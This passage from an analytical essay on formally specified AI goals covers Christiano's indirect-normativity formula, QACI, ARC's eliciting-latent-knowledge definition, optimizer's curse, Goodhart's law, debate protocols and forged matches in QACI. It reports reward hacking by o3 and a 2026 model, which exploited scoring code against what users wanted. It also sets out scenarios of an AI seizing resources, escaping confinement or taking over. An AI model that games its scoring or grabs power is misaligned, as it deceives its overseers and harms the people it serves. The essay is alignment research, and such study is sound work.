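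The search in Christiano's formula is limit-computable, because a program can keep track of the shortest model found so far that fits the brain recordings, and its guesses will eventually settle. The result returned by T, the imaginary computer, is also limit-computable if U has a fixed value in case T never finishes. The program can guess that value until T returns another. The result would stay limit-computable even if T had the halting instruction that an early reader proposed, provided that the instruction covers only ordinary programs and the reflection ends. With a stronger instruction that also covered programs using the first one, there might be no general method whose guesses eventually settle on the result.

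This leaves open how much the result of the reflection depends on its details. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the possible utility functions as a landscape in which the reflecting brain looks for the highest point. If there are many hills, the brain may stop on a lower one, and which one could depend on details such as how long the reflection lasts or whether the model can go for a walk. But the right utility function may also be visible from the top of any smaller hill, so that almost anyone who reflects for long enough will find it. The essay considers this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on.

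If the brain's reflection tends toward a single conclusion, the AI can ignore most details of the reflection, much as the prime number theorem lets us estimate how many primes lie below a large number without identifying each one. If the reflection could end in many different conclusions, the AI can rely only on the verdicts they all share, unless it can tell which conclusion the brain would reach.

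## When the AI cannot yet reason about its own goal

Even if a person's reflection tends toward a single conclusion, an AI can use that fact only if it realizes that its formula describes a person. In his torture example, Christiano assumed that an AI could follow any reasoning people can follow. The critic who proposed hiding the brain data behind a hash rejected this assumption. Hiding the data does not change the goal, but an AI that has only the formula can no longer tell what the goal is about.

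### The same goal behind a hash

The critic suggested replacing the brain recordings in Christiano's formula with a cryptographic hash of them, a short, scrambled string like those SHA-256 produces. Computing a file's hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash. The changed formula therefore begins with an extra step, trying every possible file until one has the right hash, and then continues as before.

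Recovering the recordings from a hash doesn't make the definition any worse, because nobody was going to run the original definition either. The search recovers the same recordings, so it leads to the same model of the person and the same U. People who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably counts torture as bad. The AI can't yet draw that conclusion, because it has only an arbitrary-looking string and an instruction to find a file that matches it.

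Suppose the AI has narrowed the file down to 2²⁵⁶ equally likely candidates, which is generous because brain recordings would contain far more than 256 bits of unpredictable detail. It would still need about 2²⁵⁵ trials on average, or 6 × 10⁷⁶, which would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion trials per second. The AI can't approach the answer gradually either, because changing one bit of a file scrambles its whole hash. A candidate with a single wrong bit looks no better than one that is wrong throughout.

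The critic added that the hash must be long enough to avoid collisions, which are different files with the same hash. With 2²⁵⁶ candidates and a 256-bit hash, we should expect about one wrong file to match, so the formula might model something other than the person. A 512-bit hash reduces the chance of an accidental match to about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Someone could also make the search easier by publishing most of the file. At the same speed, an AI would find 60 missing bits in about half a second, 80 in a week and 100 in some 20,000 years. All these formulas define the same U, so how hard a goal is to reason about depends on how somebody wrote it down. We can't determine that difficulty by proving that the goal is well defined.

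The example refutes the assumption that an AI can follow any reasoning people can. People's belief about the hashed formula depends on knowing that somebody scanned a brain and hashed the file, a fact that isn't in the formula. An AI could be much more intelligent than people and still not know this. So even if people can form beliefs about a formal goal, an equally capable AI might not be able to form the same beliefs from the mathematics alone.

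The hashed formula is still a valid goal, and an AI that also learns about the world might discover where the hash came from. The original formula is different because brain recordings have a structure that an AI might recognize. The critic admitted to having no strong argument that an AI couldn't build a model of a human from them, but found it implausible that an AI could do so if it began with computing power within a factor of about a hundred of what a brain emulation needs.

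### Copying people or asking them

Christiano had already considered an AI that could not reason about people unaided. He thought it would be enough for the AI to recognize that people are good at predicting one another. It could then imitate their methods or ask them.

The critic replied that an AI would need a usable model of a human before it could imitate human reasoning. This objection was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because an AI built from a language model would start with a usable model of people. The AI would still need some reason to connect that model with its formula.

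In the hash example, the AI could get that reason by asking which file has this hash. If someone hands over the brain recordings, the AI can compute their hash once and check that it matches. It doesn't have to trust the person, because a false file would almost certainly not match. But this only brings the AI back to the original formula, which it may also fail to understand.

Most questions would be harder to settle. When someone tells the AI that U will be low if it tortures anyone, it can't check the claim the way it checked the file, so it has to decide how much to trust that person's opinion about a mathematical quantity. This is a bigger obstacle than the one the critic raises, that people can't express "torture" in formal terms, because an AI that understands English doesn't need a formal definition of the word. The AI might observe that people are often right about what someone will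 conclude after a week of thought, but that is evidence about U only if the AI already believes that U is what someone would conclude after a very long time.

According to one reply in the 2012 discussion, the AI has to realize roughly what is going on in the definition, perhaps by noticing that it can watch people or ask them to learn how the definition behaves. The writer doubted the step from observing the world to drawing conclusions about mathematics.

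The AI might assume that its own world is a random draw from the simplicity prior, and know that the search in the formula also favours short programs. Since data like the recordings come from brains in its world, it could conclude that the program the search finds probably behaves like a brain too. An AI that didn't think of its world as a random draw would have no reason to make this inference. Another participant suggested letting the AI ask the hypothetical person in the formula which prior to use, but admitted that this probably wouldn't work without an earlier stage to get the AI started, because an AI has to know a good deal about that person before it can guess their answer.

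In Leake's dialogue, Ritsuko counts people among the computational resources that an AI could use. A commenter in 2012 had already joked grimly about an AI that finds it convenient to eat people while using their minds to compute the goal. An AI that needs information from people has a reason to keep them alive for as long as that need lasts, but it doesn't yet have a reason to treat them well.

### What the AI does in the meantime

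An AI that doesn't understand its goal can still work out that more computing power would help. This led to the fear that it might "eat the universe". Such an AI might spend its first years turning cities into computers and still be pursuing Christiano's formula as well as it knew how.

In 2012, one participant called such a system an "eventually-Friendly AI". "Friendly" is an older term for AI whose goals are good for people. The system's goal is correct, but it is very unsure what that goal is until it has done a lot of work. The less it knows at the start, the more inclined it will be to gather resources, which are useful for almost any goal, while sacrificing things it will later discover it values.

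The participant had in mind a simpler plan than Christiano's. In the simpler plan, an AI simulates a team of researchers for a fixed number of steps, then hands control of the world to whatever program they have written. Until the simulation ends, the AI's goal gives it no reason to protect anyone outside the simulation, so it might destroy the existing world before handing over control. The participant feared that with a goal as complicated as Christiano's U, the destructive phase might never end, and the AI would use up everything and produce nothing of value.

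Another participant was less worried, because if an AI can work out that taking over the world would serve its goal, it can probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. They thought it more likely that Christiano's AI, starting with a realistic amount of computing power, would not manage to do anything.

A good argument supports the reassuring view even if the AI knows nothing about its goal. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that U is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and a 50 percent chance of the reverse. If it decides now, its expected score is 0.5 either way. If it keeps humanity alive until it learns which is true, it can make the right choice and score 1, minus whatever it loses by waiting. Destroying humanity first would remove the choice. The AI should therefore wait unless it would lose more than 0.5 by doing so, and the loss might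 be very small. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest of the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

The AI would start on Earth, where the quickest way to get more computers might involve the land and power stations that people depend on. Waiting also helps the AI only if it expects to learn the truth about its goal, so it gains nothing by waiting if learning requires 2²⁵⁵ trials.

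A deeper problem is that the example already singles out humanity's survival as something U might depend on. An AI that didn't know what its formula was about could equally suspect that U depends on the pattern of the Moon's craters, or on the position of every grain of sand. It can't preserve all of these and also build computers. To prioritize people, it must at least suspect that the formula concerns them, and an AI with only the hashed formula has no reason to suspect this.

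If Christiano's AI understood its situation, it would have a further reason to behave well, because the people who choose U can take into account what it did while it was still ignorant. Someone in 2012 compared this to a trade in which the AI makes our world good and the people in the computation, who can't act in our world, return a high number. An AI can't make this trade until it realizes that the computation contains people.

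QACI offers no such trade. In Leake's design, the expression for scoring actions takes no input, so nothing the AI does can change its true value, and damage done during the search doesn't count against the AI. Ritsuko thinks the AI might even "drop an anvil on its own head", because it doesn't think of itself as part of the world. Even if the AI understood its goal perfectly, that wouldn't make it avoid damage while it searched for an answer. QACI therefore has to rely on confining the AI both before and after it understands its formula.

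The AI would also need a way of making decisions before it understood its goal. The argument for keeping humanity alive already assumes one, in which the AI compares expected scores and considers what it could learn later. A participant in 2012 argued that the AI's first operating principles must be good enough to begin with and must also allow fundamental correction as the people in the formula make progress. On Arbital, however, Christiano considers the case for studying decision theory now weaker than people often assume, and he is not convinced that people can't leave it to an AI. Leaving it to the people in the formula is harder, because they can't correct the AI until it has some idea of what they would say.

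### How capable the AI has to be

The AI needs to understand its goal before it becomes able to take over the world or, if it is confined as in QACI, before it becomes able to break out. There is no general reason to expect understanding to come first. Hashing the brain data makes the goal much harder to understand without making it any harder to take over the world.

Some alignment researchers want designs that do well at low power and also remain sane at high power. The usual worry is that an AI will behave well only while it is weak. An AI told to maximize human happiness might do charity work while it is about as capable as a person, then turn everything it can reach into microscopic smiling faces once it is far more capable. An AI with a formal goal may instead do harm at first, while it is too weak to understand the formula, and behave well later. Orthogonal accepts this by asking only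 for a goal that gives good results once the AI reaches some level of capability.

The demand for good results at low power also excludes ideal methods that have no computable approximation. A system could still meet the demand by spending many years working out which AI to build and then building it. An AI with a formal goal might do this, but it would have to be harmless during those years.

QACI seems to require a very capable AI, which is why a commenter on the dialogue expected that only a strongly superintelligent one could make it work. Leake's plan supports this view, because the AI has to work out from inside its confinement what a particular user would eventually want, and express the answer as a single command that launches a second AI. The second AI must keep its goal intact as it improves itself, and it must understand that it is part of the world it acts on, which the first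 AI doesn't understand about itself. Ritsuko is sure that a powerful AI could write such a command, especially if it could read its own source code. She may be right, but people couldn't test the plan on a weaker AI and watch it do something modest and useful. A weak AI's best guess at the command might launch a bad successor.

By 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems in mathematics. They reason from definitions about objects that nobody could list in full, such as the set of all prime numbers, so it is no longer plausible that a machine can reason only about things it can calculate.

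An AI working on a problem in number theory can draw on centuries of related theorems, and other people or programs can check its proofs, but it has no such support when guessing what a particular person would decide after a century of thought. Skill at proving theorems also wouldn't let an AI reverse a good hash function unless it found a flaw in the function.

Today's systems are still better candidates for pursuing a formal goal than the AI imagined in 2012, which would start with a formula and have to discover that humans exist. A direct test would be to give a current system a formula like Christiano's and the recordings, without explanation, and ask which actions the formula favours. The result would be hard to interpret if the system had been trained on published discussions of the proposal, because it might recognize the formula instead of working out what it means.

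### A definition made of easier predictions

Christiano later accepted that the critic's concern was serious. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, including things that people can't check. An appendix sketched a new way to define a utility function, and a reader asked what had been wrong with the 2012 version. Christiano answered that the old definition was meant to be precise enough that someone could write code that would produce the utility value if it ran for a very long time. His basic concern was one the reader had raised back then, that an AI might be able to acquire power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also had a smaller concern that hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, or at least different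 ones.

The new definition uses predictions that should be easy for the AI. Some are simple predictions about people, and others are about the future and would have to be made by any AI seeking power anyway. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a woman's front door tonight. She asks it about two versions of herself who might exist tomorrow, and learns that one will have missed a meal. She prefers to leave later decisions to the other, whom ARC calls H₁. The AI then predicts whom H₁ would choose as a successor, H₂, and so on through a long chain. Finally, it takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

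Each person in the chain judges only what has happened to a possible successor over a short period. No one has to evaluate the distant future until they have become, step by step, someone who understands it. Each person can also choose another person or a machine as their successor if they trust it more than their own future self.

Under ARC's approach, the AI only has to keep people safe, acquire influence that they can use for many purposes, and hold on to it until they know what they want. ARC did not expect it to predict in any detail what the later people would think. An AI can predict, without knowing anything else about their values, that future people will surely be unhappy if they find that they have lost all control over the world. One answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes a similar hope, that an AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want,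 and act in ways that keep their options open, without replacing their own moral deliberation.

The long chain of successors sounds difficult to reason about, but a hostile AI would face a similar problem, since it would have to plan for future copies of itself that gather resources for still later copies. ARC hoped that an equally capable AI working for people could reason the same way, and would only need to know in addition what people mean by being safe and how they want to develop. If no AI can plan that far ahead, an AI working for people loses nothing by concentrating on the near future. The new definition is thus meant to ensure that an AI able to take power can also understand its goal, which Christiano could not assume in 2012.

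It gives up some precision in return. ARC said the sketch was neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable, and it depends on several assumptions, including that people can stay safe and fairly happy while their AI competes for influence. The AI must also answer questions about futures that depend on actions it may never take, and ARC was unsure whether it was reasonable to ask this.

Christiano also avoided the old U because he doubted that realistic methods of eliciting knowledge would work on mathematical facts that are too complicated for people to derive. People can judge such facts only through some connection between the mathematics and the physical world. They judge U this way, by expecting the person in the formula to behave like a real one.

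The reader was not sure that the new predictions would be easy either. The chain of successors might lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very improbable. An AI needs to predict probable futures to gain power, so it may never have learned to predict people in strange ones. Even if the AI gives each day's chosen successor a 90 percent chance of existing, given the earlier choices, the whole chain has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ after a year.

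A low probability doesn't by itself make a person hard to predict. Any exact sequence of 365 ordinary days is extremely unlikely, yet we can be confident that someone will want to eat at the end of it. Prediction becomes harder if the chain leads to unfamiliar kinds of worlds. This might happen, because people choosing their favourite from a very large number of possible successors may often pick an unusual one. Christiano replied that he had in mind successors very similar to the people who will really exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He was wary of very alien successors, partly because they would be hard for an AI to reason about.

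The reader then asked how the last person in the chain, absorbed in their own life, could advise someone living today. Copying them into a simulation and explaining the situation would bring back the hypothetical people whom the new definition was meant to avoid. Christiano preferred to ask them only what they wanted from their own future. If the AI could not provide it because it had failed to gather enough influence years earlier, the AI would treat this as a reason to act differently now. But people who had grown wiser might realize that something in their past had been a mistake, and might not want to report it if a different past meant they would never have existed. Christiano did not know how to handle this problem, and doubted that the strong form of the idea could work.

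## Errors in the approximation and ways to check them

An AI that understands its formula still has only estimates of what the formula implies, and some of them will be wrong. "The AI approximates the goal" can describe two designs, and errors cause different problems in each. In one, the AI keeps the formula as its goal and picks the action with the highest expected score. In the other, somebody works out a rough version of the formula, and the AI maximizes that. The rough version is a proxy, a quantity the AI can evaluate and optimizes in place of the specified goal.

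Suppose an AI is 70 percent confident that the person in Christiano's formula would want the world remade at once. With the scores used earlier, an AI that maximizes expected value consults people, while an AI whose goal has been replaced by that best guess, as a proxy, remakes the world. If a new argument later shows that the person would be horrified, the first AI changes its plan. The second can accept the argument as a correct prediction about the person and carry on, because the person's verdict is no longer its goal.

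### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the AI's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2, so the AI will expect about 3.2 from a plan that is worth nothing. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes figures for the gap between the highest estimate and the plan's true value, which is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with 30.

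The overestimate shrinks when some options really are better than others, though more slowly than the original paper reported. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time and still overestimates the value of the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

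A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the curse makes evaluations too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all 1,000 plans are worth 0, it doesn't matter which one the AI picks. But if the AI also knows, with almost no error, that consulting people is worth 2, it will usually reject consulting for a plan that it estimates to be worth 3.2 but is actually worth 0. This becomes more likely as the number of unfamiliar plans it considers grows.

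The standard remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with prior knowledge. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The label on each of the other nine is the true number of coins plus the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

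A careful chooser could have avoided the mistake. The nine labels average 48.6, and they vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary. The contents are therefore probably similar, and the best estimate for each of the nine is close to 48.6, which is less than 50. In general, if true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and errors have standard deviation σ, an estimate V should become

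m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (V − m).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls estimates toward the mean. If the true values and errors of 1,000 plans both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest raw estimate will be about 4.6. Shrinkage halves it to 2.3, which is what that plan is worth on average. This removes the bias, but the AI will usually still miss the best of the 1,000 plans, which is worth about 3.2.

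Shrinkage requires the right τ and σ. If the AI believes that σ is 1 when it is really 3, its highest raw estimate will be about 10.3. It will shrink this to 5.1, but the plan will really be worth about 1.0. Someone choosing boxes can discover such a mistake by opening a few, but an AI with an uncomputable goal may never see a true score.

### When Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the law depends critically on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is very large.

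If true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an option that measures 10 is worth 5 on average, and a higher measurement always means a higher expected value. This changes if the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but produces huge values far more often. An option that measures 3 is then worth about 0.7 on average, and one that measures 10 only about 0.2, because it is probably an ordinary option with an enormous error. An AI that maximizes the measurement would choose the option that measures 10, even though an AI that maximizes expected value and knows what the errors are like would choose the one that measures 3.

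Proxies can also fail by leaving something out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which every good feature of the world uses up limited resources. In one example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, and the resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best result is about 3.3 of each. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a starting point of 3 of each but slightly better than a starting point of 2 of each.

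In this model, maximizing a proxy always reduces every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because the resources that support those features could raise the proxy instead. The world ends up worse than it began if losing one of those features outweighs any gain in the rest. Neth considers stopping the optimization as soon as things get worse, but this requires someone to notice the decline, and nobody could observe Christiano's U falling.

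Neth concludes that people must choose between a true utility function that is too complicated to use and a proxy that eventually fails. A formal goal is meant to avoid this choice by defining the true function for the AI and letting the AI estimate its values.

Stuart Armstrong defends the expected-value design with an example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. People care about five known variables and 100 others from a list of 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units, and investing x units in a variable raises it from 0 to √x. An AI that maximizes only the five known variables spends 200 units on each, raising each to about 14 and leaving the rest at 0.

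Armstrong then supposes that the true utility is the lowest value among the 105 variables people care about, to reflect the idea that losing any one of them would be terrible. He also supposes that some variables take 40 times as many resources to raise as the others. If 40 of the 1,000 are like this, people almost certainly care about at least one of them. An AI that maximizes expected utility without knowing exactly which variables people care about therefore raises all 1,005 to the same level, about 0.6.

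The AI behaves well here because Armstrong gave it a complete list of candidates and the correct rule for combining them. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the AI's model leaves out some key variables.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) doubts that averaging over uncertain goals is enough. He asks why a weighted average of candidate utility functions would be safe to optimize hard if each one is unsafe. Suppose an AI assigns 10 percent probability to each of ten hypotheses about its goal. A bold plan scores 1 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth, for an expected score of 0.9. A cautious plan scores 0.85 under all ten. The AI picks the bold plan, which scores 0 if the tenth hypothesis is true. That gamble is reasonable if 10 percent is the right probability for the tenth hypothesis, but disastrous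 if better reasoning would have assigned it 60 percent.

Demski's deeper objection is that the usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. In a reply to his essay, a writer who is evidently Armstrong argues that if a definite process defines the utility function, the right function is among the possibilities by definition. This argument suits formal goals well, since Christiano's formula has a particular value, but the AI still has to give that value enough weight. Demski also wants the estimates to be well calibrated, so that nobody can find a systematic error in them. Calibration mostly comes from seeing many past estimates turn out right or wrong, and he notes that it gives little protection in extreme cases of a kind the AI has rarely met.

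The *AISC team report*, from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, adds that optimal actions are usually far from the actions people have data about. The AI must then rely mostly on its prior, and limits on computation may keep it from calculating the right probabilities even if its prior is good.

One response is to optimize less. Demski mentions quantilization, in which an AI chooses at random from, say, the best-looking tenth of the actions in some trusted distribution. If catastrophic actions make up a millionth of that distribution, the AI has at most a one in 100,000 chance of choosing one, however bad its estimates are. But the trusted distribution has to contain good actions. For QACI, that would require a reasonably safe source of commands that launch a superintelligent AI, which nobody has.

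Maximizing expected value also doesn't protect against a mistake in the formula itself, because an AI with perfect estimates will still pursue a slightly wrong goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the Goodhart objection that the whole formula is a proxy for what people really value, and favors approaches to alignment that don't involve mathematical optimization.

### Closer approximations and better conduct

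A closer approximation may still lead to a worse choice. Suppose consulting people is worth 0.65 and remaking the world is worth 0.60. The AI values consulting correctly, but it overestimates both the benefits and the dangers of remaking the world by 0.2. These errors cancel out, so it consults people. If someone corrects only its estimate of the dangers, it will score remaking the world at 0.80 and do that instead, even though it now makes one fewer error.

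Economists know a general version of this problem as the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that if one sector of an economy can't be efficient, making every other sector efficient won't necessarily maximize welfare. Wiens (2019) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the underlying theorem concerns optimization in general. He quotes Amartya Sen's example of someone who prefers red wine to white but would rather drink either than a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

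The wine example works without the theorem, because nobody expects half a measure of red wine to be half as good. Lipsey and Lancaster assumed that a small change in an option makes only a small difference to its value, the case in which approximating the ideal seems most sensible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the best achievable state may still be the closest to the ideal, if we describe states by what is valuable in itself and more of each good is always better.

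Greater accuracy about one part of a formula can help or hurt, depending on the AI's other errors. If an AI maximizes expected value with sound probabilities, gaining information without using resources never lowers its expected score, though a particular true fact may lead it to a worse action. An AI that uses a proxy has no such assurance, because improving the proxy in one respect may remove an error that was offsetting another.

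### Experiments on systems that optimize a score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a proxy fails. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

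One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in gold score then fitted the formula

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from those the model would normally give, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it has vanished, and beyond it the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized them. Larger reward models held up longer.

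More capable systems also find faults in the scoring itself. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research tasks. For example, when o3 was asked to speed up a program, it found the correct answer already computed by the scoring code and returned that. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

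A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR was estimating how long a software task the model could complete, measured in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range METR considers reliable, and even the lower one depends on METR having caught the cheating. OpenAI required METR to submit its post for approval.

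These findings are direct evidence about AIs that maximize a proxy, but weaker evidence about an AI whose goal is the formula itself. Such an AI gains nothing by fooling a scorer, because a forged score doesn't change U. But if it estimates U with a fixed, learned model and searches millions of plans for the one this model rates highest, the model has the same role as Gao and colleagues' reward model, and the search will find its errors. To avoid this, the AI has to be suspicious of unusually high estimates, as the chooser should have been of the box marked 60.

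o3 could report what its user wanted and still do something else. This result also weakens the optimistic argument that language models, being good at predicting what people would think, have the ability that a formal goal needs.

### What counts as a valid approximation

In an online discussion of how to infer human values, a participant, apparently Vanessa Kosoy, objected that exact predictions of a very long deliberation may be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what makes an approximate prediction valid without specifying the goal in some other way. If two systems disagree about what a person would conclude after a thousand years of deliberation, and nobody will ever see the conclusion, designers need some standard for choosing between them. Any standard they can apply, such as agreement with the person's present opinions, looks like a second definition of the goal.

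In a reply that is evidently his, Christiano says he would build a system that maximizes U given its uncertainty about U, rather than one that predicts the result of the deliberation. He thinks this approach already captures the right notion of an approximate prediction.

The reply works as a definition. The quality of a choice â can be its shortfall,

U(a*) − U(â),

where a* is the best available action. This uses only the original goal. It is also a better standard than average accuracy, since an AI could be right about 99 percent of actions and choose one from the other 1 percent.

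But nobody can calculate the shortfall, so designers can't use it to choose which system to build. The phrase "given its uncertainty" also assumes that the AI's probabilities are reasonable, and a system with absurd probabilities would maximize its expected score too. Kosoy's optimal estimators and Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors are attempts to define reasonable probabilities without mentioning human values, but neither limits the shortfall on any given day. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who has to test such an AI, but weaker against the claim that the AI's task is well defined.

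### Debate before a weaker judge

People who can't calculate U might still be able to judge an argument about it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which AI has won.

Chess shows how a judge can settle a question that is far too hard for them to answer alone. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win, the other denies it, and they play a game with the first debater as White. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge only needs to recognize checkmate and doesn't have to examine the other 10¹²⁰ lines of play.

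Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A judge who hears from only one debater can settle only the questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

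Neither formula fits within PSPACE, because Christiano's imaginary computer has unlimited memory and QACI contains uncomputable parts. Debate can handle some uncomputable questions in principle. If one debater falsely claims that a program never stops, the other can win by naming the step where it stops. But perfect debaters would have to know that step, and no real AI could always find it.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras tried to make the debaters more realistic in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. But the protocols cover only questions that a feasible computation could answer, possibly with the help of human judgements. When those judgements are partly random, the answer must also not be too sensitive to their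 exact probabilities.

QACI's repeated days seem well suited to this kind of debate. Suppose two AIs disagree about what a chain of a thousand days would produce. One states the message the user would write on day 500, and the other says whether the mistake lies before or after that message. Ten rounds of halving narrow the disagreement to a single day. The real user can then read that day's notes and say whether they would have written the disputed reply.

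However, an honest debater would have to know the message from day 500, and nobody can predict a million bits of someone's notes exactly, so the debater could offer only a probable summary. The debate also assumes that the formula has located this user, which the user can't confirm by reading notes.

Arguments built from probable claims have another weakness. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into a hundred plausible parts, at least one of which is wrong, so that neither side can find the wrong one. The honest debater then knows that the argument fails but can't show where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which one AI, the prover, divides a claim into parts and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover must then say whether each probability is too high or too low, and the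 debate continues with one of the parts. The estimator can win without finding the flaw if it gives probabilities that the prover can't show to be mistaken.

The honest side is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. An argument about the size of the prime count could be stable, but one about whether the count is odd or even could not. A claim that almost all reflective people would reject torture may well have a stable argument. A claim about which of two AI designs a user would prefer after centuries of reflection may have none, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

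Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) covers limits that apply to any method. He treats alignment as a task in which several agents exchange messages until they roughly agree about a set of objectives. He proves that with enough agents or objectives, the necessary communication becomes impractical, however rational the agents are. This is less of an obstacle for Christiano's formula and QACI, since both rely on one person's verdict.

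His other main result is that checking a limited sample from a large space of situations will miss rare but very bad ones, which a system that optimizes hard can exploit. If a harmful situation comes up once in a million cases, 10,000 random tests have a 99 percent chance of including no instance of it. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. QACI produces a single command, so people would have to examine it closely. The command may be a program for building an AI more capable than the one that wrote it.

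## Connecting the formula to the world and to a trained system

An AI could estimate every score in QACI's formula correctly and still launch the wrong successor, because the formula might refer to the wrong person or to nobody. QACI has to locate its user among all computable universes by searching for long strings of data, and anything with matching strings in the right order counts as the user. Leake calls a match in the wrong place a mislocation, which would be naive if it happened by accident and adversarial if someone caused it to try to take control of the formula.

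### Accidents and forgeries

An accidental match might be a "Boltzmann blob", a patch of randomly moving matter that happens to contain the right data. Nobody would be there to answer the question, but the formula rescales the answers under each hypothesis to total 1, so any accidental answers would receive that hypothesis's full weight. Leake hopes this will do little harm, because the formula averages over all the scoring functions it finds.

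Suppose the user's own answers have 60 percent of the weight and score consulting people at 0.67 and remaking the world at 0.63. The other 40 percent belongs to 10,000 accidental functions that assign numbers between 0 and 1 at random. Their average for any action will be close to 0.5, typically within about 0.003. The user's answers put consulting ahead by 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024, while the accidental functions shift the difference by only about 0.002. They mostly cancel out like this only if they are unrelated to one another. If many of them were short expressions that give high scores to any action beginning with a zero, they would all push the AI toward the same actions.

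Forgers would design their answers to favor the same action. If every forgery scores that action at 1 and all others at 0, forgeries with 4 percent of the weight are enough to make the AI remake the world instead of consulting people. With a little over 40 percent, forgers can make the AI choose an action that the user would score at 0. The formula could instead draw one scoring function at random, which would give forgers with 4 percent of the weight a 4 percent chance of complete control, but the accidents in the earlier example would then decide the outcome 40 percent of the time.

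Leake expects most forgeries to come from alien superintelligences and from AIs built on Earth, including AIs that QACI itself produces. QACI favors the match nearest in time, which gives some protection against later forgeries on Earth. But Leake and Persson apply this preference separately to each pair of programs that could locate the data, so a forger can put the data somewhere that a shorter program can find, perhaps in a simple pattern covering much of a planet. If each bit halves the weight, a program 30 bits shorter has about a billion times the weight. Suppose the user answers after one day and the forger after a thousand. The longer delay reduces the forgery's relative weight by a factor of only about a million, because the time weights shrink with the square of the delay. Other things being equal, the forgery would outweigh the real answer by about a thousand to one.

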